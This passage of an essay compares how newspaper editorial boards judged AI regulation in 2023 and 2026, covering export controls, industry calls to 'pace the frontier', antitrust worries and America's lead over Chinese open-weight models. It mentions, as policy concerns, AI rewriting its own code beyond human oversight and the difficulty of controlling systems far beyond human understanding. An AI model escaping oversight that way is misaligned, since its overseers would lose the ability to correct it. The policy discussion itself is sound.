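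The board can consistently want tests and dislike these controls, because arbitrary decisions by examiners are no reason to abolish testing. Its position also matches what it wrote about SB 1047 in 2024, when it accepted the bill's aim but complained that the rules were vague.

The May editorial probably went further. Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk* paraphrases a Financial Times article that it doesn't name, but which matches the editorial in subject and date. That article supported the 90-day voluntary scheme as a limited but meaningful step and called for a longer-term international vetting network, to which Britain's institute would contribute. It also warned that a serious accident could set off a backlash against the whole industry. The Chernobyl reactor explosion in 1986 set off such a backlash against nuclear power, so even an investor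 who didn't care about safety for its own sake would have a reason to want the tests.

If the 2023 article was also the board's, its thinking has moved. Then it recommended "governance by accident" for consumer products. By May 2026 the board was writing about how to prevent the accident. (A signed article that the paper ran on 15 June, calling the suspension of Mythos a gift to China, commits only its writer.)

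*Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), a Bloomberg editorial of 24 April, praised Anthropic for withholding its Mythos model, publishing a detailed account of it, briefing the government and helping companies to fix the flaws it had found. The editorial called this "exactly the kind of public-spirited process that one would hope" for. That praise fits the editors' claim in 2023 that companies have every incentive to make their products safe. A week earlier, the Financial Times had concluded from the same events that America was relying too heavily on such behaviour.

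Anthropic's restraint is good evidence about Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the next company to build such a model, which may be under more pressure to sell, will do the same. By praising that restraint, Bloomberg also conceded, as it had not in its 2023 editorial, that a company may be right to keep a finished model from the public for safety reasons. That leaves the question of who should decide when the company would rather sell. The June controls were one answer, but two searches found no Bloomberg editorial on them. In *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote that AI badly needed government oversight and that Britain was better placed than America to provide it, but she was not writing for the editorial board.

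Several searches likewise found no Wall Street Journal editorial on the June controls. The nearest evidence is a late February editorial about Trump's earlier ban on federal agencies using Anthropic's products, which he imposed because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Raw Story's *'Needless display of brute punishment'* (2026) quotes the editorial at length. The board thought the Pentagon "within its rights to stop working with the company", arguing that a firm cannot sell the military a missile and then haggle over targets. But it called the wider ban a "needless display of brute government punishment" and said that China's army was the winner. AlterNet's *'China wins'* (2026) quotes a similar passage, in which the board said the administration had turned a modest dispute into a self-destructive show of force.

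The board distinguished between a government that declines to buy a product and one that uses its power to punish the seller. The export controls fit neither case, because officials stopped a private company from selling to private customers, which is a heavier intervention than a purchasing ban, but did so on grounds of national security. The board takes that reason seriously. Its February editorial suggests that it would have disliked controls that seemed vindictive, but the editorial doesn't show what the board would think of an orderly approval system with published rules, the kind that The Economist and probably the Financial Times would accept. The Journal's opinion newsletter gave a hint in September, when it was suspicious of AI chiefs' calls for a slowdown and, as *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises it, warned that regulatory overreaction has drawbacks of its own.

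## The slowdown that AI companies asked for in 2026

The executives whom the Journal's newsletter distrusted were asking for a slowdown that their industry had refused in 2023, when no leading laboratory paused. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic, more than 1,200 AI workers and then the heads of the largest laboratories called for slower development, and some of them wanted the government to enforce it. Editors who had defended the companies against the 2023 letter now had to decide whether to believe the companies' own calls to slow down.

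### The June and July proposals

Anthropic was the first to ask, urging laboratories in June to adopt restraint that outsiders could verify. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes a mechanism that could enforce and monitor "an optional pause or slowdown of development", in response to the danger that AI could rewrite its own code beyond human oversight. The fear is that each system will help build a better one, faster than before, until researchers can no longer check one model properly before the next arrives.

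Dispatches thought the idea far too small for such a danger and called it "a plaintive wail from the committee-room". Improve the News, a site that sets opposing views side by side, gives the opposite objection, that pausing research makes things more dangerous because "defenses against misuse need hands-on experience". That is a fair objection to a complete halt, but a weaker one to a slowdown that leaves existing models on the market, since defenders would have longer to work with each model.

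On 28 July, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted Washington's help to plan a slowdown. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, put the number of signatories at about 1,337 and said they included chief scientists and company founders. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

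The staff wanted somebody to develop a way to slow AI development, but left open when to use it. An editor could support that without believing that a slowdown was due. "Automated AI development" means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, and the companies expected it soon. According to SmarterX, OpenAI had an internal target of 2028 for AI systems to do a significant fraction of its research, and Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold that would be met if the rate of progress doubled.

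Sam Altman said the same week that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why no laboratory simply did so. Two laboratories are both safer if they both slow down than if they both race. But a laboratory that slows down alone loses customers to the other and reduces the danger only a little, so each has a reason to race whatever its rival does. An agreement to slow down helps only if each side can check that the other is keeping it.

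### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Public warnings grew sharper in early September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", and two days later the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier".

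Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a plan in three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories, with "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". Amodei named METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as the kind of group he had in mind. He also wanted Congress to require transparency and third-party audits. And he wanted the companies to talk to each other about their pace, with the government there to "mediate or at least enable these discussions" for antitrust reasons. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile column by Erick Erickson, quotes these passages. (Erickson says that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote nearly all of it.)

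Together, the parts address the laboratories' dilemma. The discussions would settle how fast to go, the evaluators would let each company see whether the others were keeping to that pace, and the law would apply to companies that had not volunteered.

Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, reports that Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and that Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the general direction. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

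These endorsements were easy to give, since two executives can agree on pacing frontier AI development and still disagree about whether that means a week's delay or a year's. Musk's three-word endorsement committed him to nothing, and he had founded an AI company within four months of signing the 2023 letter. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement a rare moment but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

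### The opposition

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that laboratories train their models on, appeared with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a San Francisco conference on 15 September. Huang's advice was "Run as fast as you can", according to the Guardian's account, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes.

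David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired the president's science and technology council, attacked the request for antitrust relief. In a reply quoted by The Patriot Post, he told the companies to stop claiming they needed the law set aside so they could "form a cartel". He also denied that METR was independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

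President Trump called the warnings a "HOAX", according to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). It adds that many in his administration feared a pause would help China and hurt a stock market heavy with AI companies. If the danger is a hoax, no version of the plan is worth having, but someone who objects to a cartel might accept a plan that the companies had no part in drafting, or one that Congress wrote.

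The argument only partly followed party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban "artificial superintelligence", and two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, pressed ahead with state rules despite Trump's hands-off approach. Vice President JD Vance said the companies were begging for regulation. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* adds that nobody seemed willing to slow the race.

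On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. The accord did little to resolve the dilemma, because a signatory that sped up again would gain customers and face no legal penalty. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

### The second round, in November

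On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, the companies tried again. Amodei published a second essay that relied much more on the state. It proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and let officials stop a training run or a release. VandeHei and Allen report that he argued only a legal mandate would "ensure universal compliance". The draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October would have let officials block a model only through a court, and only when disaster was imminent.

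The most original proposal was a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, lists a "speed limit" among Amodei's principles. Its purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which had worried Anthropic in June.

A fixed wait does work rather like a speed limit. Suppose a laboratory takes 180 days to develop each model and starts the next as soon as it has finished. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce its output from two models a year to about one and a half. If AI researchers later cut the job to 30 days, the laboratory could produce twelve models a year without the rule but only three or four with it. The wait costs little while progress is slow and bites hard once progress runs away. (A laboratory could recover some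 of the time by letting human researchers prepare the next model during the wait.)

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A laboratory would have to prove that its safeguards worked before it crossed each limit. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals match what its makers intended, if it was vastly beyond human understanding. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control.

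VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this. Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks.

Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture, and wrote that the rules would not work "for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses were adopting. A law that covered only frontier systems would exempt those models. Safety advocates answer that small models are dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their guardrails. A wider exemption would weaken the charge of capture but leave more models unregulated.

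### What the Journal's newsletter reveals

*Media Monitor*'s summary of the Journal's opinion newsletter, dated 20 September, is the closest thing to a verdict on the September calls from any of the four papers. According to the summary, the Journal was sceptical of the executives' motives, since their warnings that AI threatens humanity may be self-interested. It also made some concession to caution and warned about the costs of excessive regulation. The summary's wording may not match the board's.

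Searches have not found an editorial behind the newsletter, and there may not be one. The summary credits everything in the newsletter to the editorial board, but most of the other items promote articles by named writers, such as the columnist Allysia Finley on school test scores. The item on AI executives names no writer, which makes an editorial more likely.

Even taken as the board's opinion, the three points leave most of the plan unjudged. Regulatory overreaction is harmful by definition, so the warning is uninformative until somebody identifies a rule that would be an overreaction. The summary doesn't mention a federal power to stop training, which is clearly regulation, a voluntary visit by METR, which is not, or an antitrust waiver. It does include a suspicion about motives, which others developed at greater length.

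### Does self-interest discredit the warning?

Anthropic's critics pointed to its commercial interests. Karpf, who agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In the Washington Examiner column *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argued that the company needed AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue kept accelerating. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, thought a race costing billions might simply be a poor sales pitch.

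The slowdown could be a good idea even if the companies asking for it stand to gain. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came out for international limits on them in 1986, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes, but the chemicals were still destroying the ozone layer. America's big airlines were comfortable for decades under the Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new major carrier between 1938 and 1978, and passengers paid higher fares as a result. The companies stood to gain from the rules in both cases, but whether the rules were warranted depended on their effects on the ozone layer and on fares.

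Motive matters more when the evidence of danger is the company's own word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an editor thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory has seen something alarming, and that an alarmed laboratory would call for a slowdown 60% of the time. If a laboratory that had seen nothing would make the same call 50% of the time to hobble its rivals, the call should raise the editor's estimate only to about 23%. If it would make the call only 10% of the time, because slowing down is expensive, the estimate should rise to 60%.

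One way to judge whether a warning is sincere is to ask what the person gave up by making it. Anthropic's six-week delay was a real but modest sacrifice, and the company reported it itself. Coxon gave up a job. The employees who signed the July statement are harder to judge, because many people at AI companies own shares in their employers and would profit from a protected market. But it would be hard to get more than a thousand people at competing firms to join in a pretence.

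Some of the evidence does not depend on trusting Amodei or anyone else. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency group to review such discoveries.

Another weakness of the argument from motives is that critics have used it against both laggards and leaders. The Economist suspected Musk in 2023 because he was behind and would gain if his rivals stopped. Karpf suspects Amodei partly because Anthropic is ahead. A slowdown cannot give the leader and the laggard an advantage over each other. It could strengthen both against newcomers and customers, which is what Sacks meant by a cartel, and his version of the argument is the one worth testing.

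Opponents of the slowdown can also be suspected of self-interest. Huang sells more chips if the AI race continues, and The Week notes that Trump's family business has invested heavily in AI. An editor who discounts Amodei's warning because he has an interest in it should discount Huang's advice for the same reason, and then judge the plan on its merits.

### A cartel or a safety pact

A cartel and a safety pact are hard to tell apart from the outside because the members of both would do better by holding back together, but each has a reason to cheat. A cartel's restraint harms its customers, while a safety pact's restraint is supposed to benefit the public. A slowdown in AI could do both, by delaying better products and lowering the risk.

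In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so rivals who agree to delay their products risk being sued. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI within eight days of Amodei's essay, basing their complaint on the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

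The companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse" and offered another way to structure safety talks until what they saw as better leadership arrived in Washington.

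The risk of abuse depends on how "broad" the exemption is. An exemption that covered only safety tests and the timing of training runs, with officials present and an expiry date, would be difficult to abuse, but one that covered any conversation the companies chose to call safety would let them discuss prices too. Companies can also slow down without an exemption, as Anthropic did when it delayed its own training run without asking anybody. Congress could impose one pace on every laboratory, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. An exemption is therefore most useful as a stopgap, and Amodei's turn to legislation in November made it less necessary.

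Motive matters a lot in deciding who should write the rule. An executive can tell the truth about a danger and still draft a rule that suits his company, by setting a threshold that catches a competitor or by choosing a friendly examiner. Karpf advised taking Amodei "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". Sacks's complaint about METR is relevant here too, but even if he is right about the connections, it would not show that inspections are useless.

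Banking offers a better arrangement. Federal examiners have long worked in the offices of America's largest banks, but the banks do not choose them. Under the voluntary version of Amodei's plan, a lab would decide which evaluators to let in and could presumably ask them to leave. A public body could instead appoint the evaluators and protect their right to report what they found, which would meet Sacks's objection and keep the inspections.

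Sacks drew a different conclusion. He treated the companies' request for regulation mainly as a reason to refuse it, although if they cannot be trusted to write the rules, the obvious remedy is for somebody else to write them. The Journal's newsletter, as summarised, risks the same mistake when it pairs doubts about the executives with a warning about overregulation. The more an editor distrusts the companies, the less sense it makes to let them regulate themselves, as the White House accord did.

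### The papers' verdicts in 2023 and 2026

By 2026 the proposal had changed a good deal. The 2023 letter had no system for checking a pause and no clear end to it. Amodei's version slows development without stopping it, puts inspectors on site and ends each wait on a known date. It is weaker on laboratories abroad, which American evaluators cannot enter. OpenAI's version requires a company to "prove" its safeguards, so somebody has to define what would count as proof. Tyler Cowen raised the same difficulty with the letter in 2023.

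For the Journal there is no comparison to make, since no editorial on the 2023 letter has turned up either.

It is not yet known how the Financial Times board judged the September plan. A 2023 article, probably by the board, called pauses pointless without "clearer governance regimes". The letter was written in the hope that better governance would follow a pause, while Amodei's second essay proposes putting both into one statute. On that point the proposal has moved closer to the newspaper's position, and the board could support it without changing its mind. The board would find the White House accord harder to support, because it had complained in April that America trusted the industry too much to police itself.

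The Economist's view of AI's gravest dangers has changed. In 2023 it ranked them far below everyday ones, and in 2024 it judged existential risk too hard to quantify to legislate against. *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?* (2026), its cover leader of 23 July, opens with the prospect that the most advanced models will soon think better than people. The subtitle is "Not even its creators know how to keep up". The leader appeared five days before the staff statement and seven weeks before Amodei's essay, so it does not judge either. Searches found no later leader on the slowdown.

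The paper's other 2026 articles suggest what it might accept. In early July it wanted research groups and foreign testers to help an industry body examine models, so it could hardly object to outside evaluators in principle. That body would have brought competitors together under government oversight, which is close to what Amodei wanted from his discussions, though the paper did not address antitrust. The paper also wanted politicians to set goals and "stand back", so it would probably have objected to officials stopping a training run.

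The paper's main objection to holding back finished models does not apply to Amodei's proposed wait. The editors feared that advances would build up in private and then arrive all at once. Amodei's wait would slow the advances themselves, because companies could not use a new model to build its successor until the period was over, though customers could use it in the meantime. The paper therefore has a reason to prefer his proposal to the release controls of June.

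No Bloomberg editorial on the slowdown from after 12 September has turned up either. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) thought Amodei had not gone far enough, and noted his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Her view is her own, and it is very different from that of the editorial board, which warned about opposition to progress in 2023.

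In hindsight, the weakest part of that 2023 editorial is its account of incentives. The editors denied that the industry was in an "out-of-control race" and held that companies had "every incentive" to make their products safe. Three years later Amodei wrote of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives", and the heads of rival laboratories agreed that they needed to slow down. If the executives meant it, market incentives had not made their companies cautious enough. If they were exaggerating to shut out competitors, then companies will mislead the public about safety when it is profitable, which is no more reassuring. The board could still oppose the slowdown, but it would need a different argument from the one it used in 2023, such as the benefits lost through delay or the difficulty of enforcing a slowdown abroad.

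## The argument from competitiveness and innovation

Three days after Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge over China. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted laboratories to answer for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead. Reuters reported both remarks, which are cited here from Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bloomberg's editors further object that slowing AI forgoes the growth it would bring. Only this argument about growth would still apply if China slowed down too, though people often treat it and the argument about China as one.

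### The premises

The competitiveness argument has four premises:

1. The restriction slows developers at home.
2. Developers in rival countries do not slow down, or slow down less.
3. It matters who leads, whether for security, for income or for influence over how the world uses AI.
4. The loss from a smaller lead exceeds the harm that the restriction prevents.

The argument works only if all four claims hold, and how well they hold depends on the policy. The argument barely applies to California's SB 53, which makes companies publish a safety framework and hardly slows them. It applies more to a six-month halt to training, which plainly does slow them. Editors most easily forget to weigh the loss against the harm, because that requires some estimate of the harm, and a writer who discusses only the lead in effect treats the harm as zero.

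In its editorial on AI taxes, Bloomberg Opinion argues that if America hinders AI adoption while other countries move ahead, it will be choosing "accelerating decline relative to its leading competitors". The board assumes that other countries will move ahead, and it weighs America's decline against the harm of lost jobs.

In July 2026 The Economist called a permanent block on new models "unworkable" because Chinese laboratories were close behind. It also accepted short delays, so it must think that preventing harm is sometimes worth losing some of the lead. The Journal's board assumes that the lead matters, since in February it named China's army as the winner when Washington punished Anthropic. But it was objecting to a vindictive purchasing ban, and how it would weigh the lead against a safety rule is unknown. The Financial Times warned in June that opaque controls could hamper AI development.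 That argument depends only on restrictions slowing developers, and would apply equally without Chinese competition.

### How far ahead America is

Analysts usually estimate America's lead by comparing the best closed models, which are American, with the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general capability index and finds the day a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

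The measured lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. It stood at 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that customers had been able to use the model through Moonshot's own service since 23 October, and counting from that day the lag was only 52 days. The true lag could also be longer than measured, because American laboratories may have reached the same score earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka acknowledges.

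In cybersecurity the gap is about twice as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. The top open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

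Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2% on an American and British test that month, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Nobody can convert that difference into months without knowing how fast the scores rise, so it may not be the much wider gap it sounds like.

The estimated gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests probably understate the gap.

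The overall gap changed little between October 2025 and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of three months for the first date and four for the second. Epoch AI estimates that the four-month gap was about the difference in capability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An editor who writes that China is "close behind" could mean anything from two months to ten, depending on the skill and the test.

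### What a six-month pause would do to the lead

If American laboratories stopped for six months while Chinese ones carried on at their usual pace, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month, and a three-month lead would become a three-month deficit. So an editor who cares mainly about cyberwarfare could accept a pause that an editor who cares about AI in general would reject.

The assumption about China's pace is doubtful, because followers learn partly from the leader. They can train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. They can also read the leader's papers, hire its staff and skip experiments that it has shown to be dead ends.

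But a follower can learn this way only until it catches up. If America began three months ahead, China could spend the first half of the pause catching up as fast as ever by learning from the better models still on the market. After that it would have to make advances on its own and would probably slow down. If America began seven months ahead, China would still have better American models to copy when the pause ended, so depending on them would not slow it. The table shows where America would stand after six months.

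| American lead before the pause | China keeps its usual pace | China moves at half speed once level | China cannot advance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1 month ahead | 1 month ahead | 1 month ahead |
| 3 months | 3 months behind | 1.5 months behind | Level |

There is little evidence about which column is right. After American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026, Chinese models had about two quiet months. Some people took this as proof that the Chinese could not progress without copying. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, presents Kimi K3.1 Pro as the counterexample because it improved on K3 despite the defences. It also cites Moonshot's claim that K3's gains came from the company's own innovations in model design.

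Kimi's progress is evidence against the view that Chinese laboratories only copy. But it is weak evidence of how fast they would advance if no one were ahead of them, because K3.1 Pro still trailed the best closed model when it was released, and Moonshot could have collected useful data before the defences tightened.

A slowdown would erode the lead more gradually than a pause. In the earlier example of a 180-day development cycle, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would cut the laboratories' pace by a quarter to a third. If China did not slow down, a three-month lead would last nine to twelve months and a seven-month lead about two years. Negotiators could get a lot done in two years but would have little time in nine months.

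Amodei also wanted to slow China down. In his September essay, he urged the US government to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of Chinese hands. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he also urged officials to close two ways round such a ban, chip smuggling and the remote use of foreign computing power. Chip controls address the premise that rivals carry on, and they don't need Beijing's consent, but they may well make it harder to get that consent for anything else. The Chinese experts Qi quotes thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate were trying to contain China.

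### One short lead, two conclusions

In the week after Amodei's essay, commentators drew opposite lessons from China's closeness in AI, though the same three-month gap could support either lesson. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, a signed article in UnHerd, Leavy (2026) argued that limits on one side help the other. The Atlantic Council's *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026) called for putting the threat from frontier AI at the top of the agenda when the two presidents met.

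Those who call restrictions futile argue that a country can keep a dangerous capability out of circulation only until someone elsewhere publishes a model that has it. If the gap is three months, a ban on release delays its spread by three months. The rival's model does not have to be the best in the world. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the best models at hacking, yet it turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

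The case for an agreement starts from the same fact. If a Chinese company will soon give away an equally capable model, America gains little safety from having built one first, because terrorists can download the Chinese version. Only limits that cover both countries would keep the capability from them for longer than the time Chinese companies need to catch up.

These conclusions are compatible, since someone who thinks unilateral limits are futile has more reason to want a treaty. Johnson said that a moratorium would hand the advantage to China, but instead of going on to call for a treaty, he said that AI companies could regulate themselves, which doesn't follow. An editor who argues from a short lead to no limits at all also has to assume that China would refuse an agreement or cheat on it. That may be true, but it is a claim about diplomacy and inspection that benchmarks can't test.

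A short lead also makes it harder to show that the lead matters. If America is seven months ahead, it can pause for six and stay in front, but if it is three months ahead, it has only a small advantage to give up. Opponents of a pause can reply that being ahead matters more than the size of the lead. For example, once AI systems do most AI research, whoever is a few weeks ahead might pull away for good.

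This position is coherent, but it is awkward for an editor who regards loss of control as guesswork, because it depends on the same forecast of runaway progress that alarms the people who want to slow down. If progress is that fast, the winner may also struggle to control what it has built. With slower progress, falling three months behind is a minor commercial setback from which the losing side can recover.

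### Bloomberg's case for growth

Before its remark about competitors, the editorial on AI taxes makes a case for innovation that does not depend on foreign competition. Innovation raises productivity, the editors argue, and productivity makes higher living standards possible. A technology that saves much labour will disrupt some jobs, and the editors think AI's potential is enormous "precisely because it threatens great disruption".

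More moderate advocates of a tax want to steer AI towards helping workers rather than replacing them. Bloomberg Opinion accepts the distinction in theory but thinks no one could write it into a tax code. Most jobs are bundles of tasks, and automating one task frees a worker for the rest. A program that drafts a solicitor's letters replaces some of the solicitor's work and makes the solicitor more productive at the rest, so an official would have to decide whether to tax it or reward it. The editors add that AI is too new for anyone to predict which skills employers will want.

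They would rather help people adjust. They want states to relax rules on who may practise an occupation, so that nurse practitioners, for instance, could take on work previously limited to doctors. They also want unemployment insurance to stop discouraging employers from hiring people they may not keep. Their other proposals are a stronger safety net for displaced workers, tax rewards for retraining, a larger earned income tax credit (which tops up low wages) and a shift from taxing wages to taxing consumption. The editors would favour these policies with or without AI, so adopting them carries little risk if the forecasts of mass displacement turn out wrong.

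The proposals on wages show that the board doesn't object to changing the relative cost of people and machines. A tax on AI gives employers more reason to hire by making machines more expensive. A wage subsidy does the same by making workers cheaper, and nobody has to give up a useful machine. The subsidy has to be funded, though, and the board doesn't estimate the cost.

The board's conclusion depends on its argument about productivity and would hold without the sentence about foreign competitors. An agreement with China to tax AI at the same rate would therefore not persuade the board.

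### From lost jobs to irreversible harm

The editorial doesn't discuss catastrophe, and the board may not think its reasoning applies there, but parts of it do. If officials cannot tell AI that assists workers from AI that replaces them, they may be no better at telling a dangerous training run from a safe one. The 2023 pause had this weakness, and anyone who drafts a limit on training has to deal with it.

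The preference for helping people afterwards suits job losses but applies poorly to a disaster such as an engineered pandemic, because later help cannot reverse deaths. A displaced worker can retrain, move or draw benefits, and a more productive economy has more money to pay for all three. Even a man of 60 in a one-company town, who may never earn as much again, can still get some help from the state.

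The editors infer from AI's novelty that governments shouldn't try to direct it. This is good advice when mistakes show up early and someone can correct them, because governments learn more and lose little by waiting. When a mistake might be permanent, uncertainty is a reason for governments to go slowly with AI until they know more.

The editors say that slowing AI makes no more sense than delaying electrification in the 1880s. But cities did interfere with electrification when it killed people. In 1889, after a lineman died on overhead wires in front of a Manhattan crowd, New York's mayor sent workmen to cut down unsafe lines, and parts of the city went dark for a time. Electrification continued with safer wiring. The comparison is therefore a better argument against a tax meant to save lamplighters' jobs than against a safety rule.

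In its December 2025 editorial on a single rule book, Bloomberg cited an estimate that generative AI could add $7 trillion to the world economy over a decade. Spread evenly, that is $350 billion every six months. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, so in money alone, losing $350 billion to a six-month delay would be worthwhile if the delay made a disaster that destroyed a year's output about a third of a percentage point less likely.

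An opponent of the pause can fairly say that nobody has shown a six-month delay would reduce the danger by that much, or at all. That argument is about the probability of disaster and whether delay lowers it, and growth forecasts are not evidence about either. Some patients would also die during a delay while waiting for medicines that AI might have found sooner. An editorial board that cited these deaths would need to compare them with the deaths a restriction might prevent.

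### Europe's delayed rules

The European Union has recently slowed its own regulation, partly for competitiveness. The heavy duties its AI Act places on high-risk uses of AI were to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 (Euronews, 2025). The European Parliament adopted the package containing the delay, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

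The competitiveness argument fits this law poorly. The high-risk rules cover uses of AI rather than the training of frontier models, and American and Chinese companies that sell such systems in Europe must obey them too. Europe also has no lead in frontier models to protect. The innovation argument fits better, because a bank or hospital that must wait for a certified system forgoes the productivity gains in the meantime.

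The delay also had a practical reason. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* finds that by June 2026 the EU had not officially listed any of the new technical standards that companies were to follow. Most of the bodies that would check compliance had not yet been designated, and certification takes nine to 24 months. A company that started in June 2026 would finish between March 2027 and June 2028, so even the new deadline may be too early for some. But the article suggests that unreadiness was not the only cause, citing a Reuters report that the Commission acted after pushback from big technology companies.

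Critics of the delay worry about harms that fall between lost jobs and catastrophe. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, an advocacy group, told Euronews that a biased model could deny someone a loan, or raise an insurance premium, without the person's knowledge. A court can correct such a wrong afterwards, so Bloomberg's general preference for remedies after the fact over rules in advance ought to suit it, but only if the victim finds out and has some way to sue. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* notes that the Commission has also withdrawn a proposed directive on lawsuits over harm from AI.

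Searches found no unsigned editorial on the delay from Bloomberg, the Financial Times or the Journal, and it is not yet clear whether The Economist took a position on it. The closest is a signed Bloomberg column, *Europe's AI Law Needs a Smart Pause, Not a Stop* (Olson, 2025), which gives only its writer's view. In 2023 The Economist found the draft law's categories too elaborate, so it might have supported a delay that legislators used to simplify them.

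The article, probably by the Financial Times editorial board, called pauses in AI development pointless unless governments could put clearer rules in place. A pause in regulation can also be judged by whether it leads to clearer rules. Verfassungsblog, which argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, finds the changes to the Act "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels has only gained time.

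## How much weight catastrophe gets, in editorials and in signed columns

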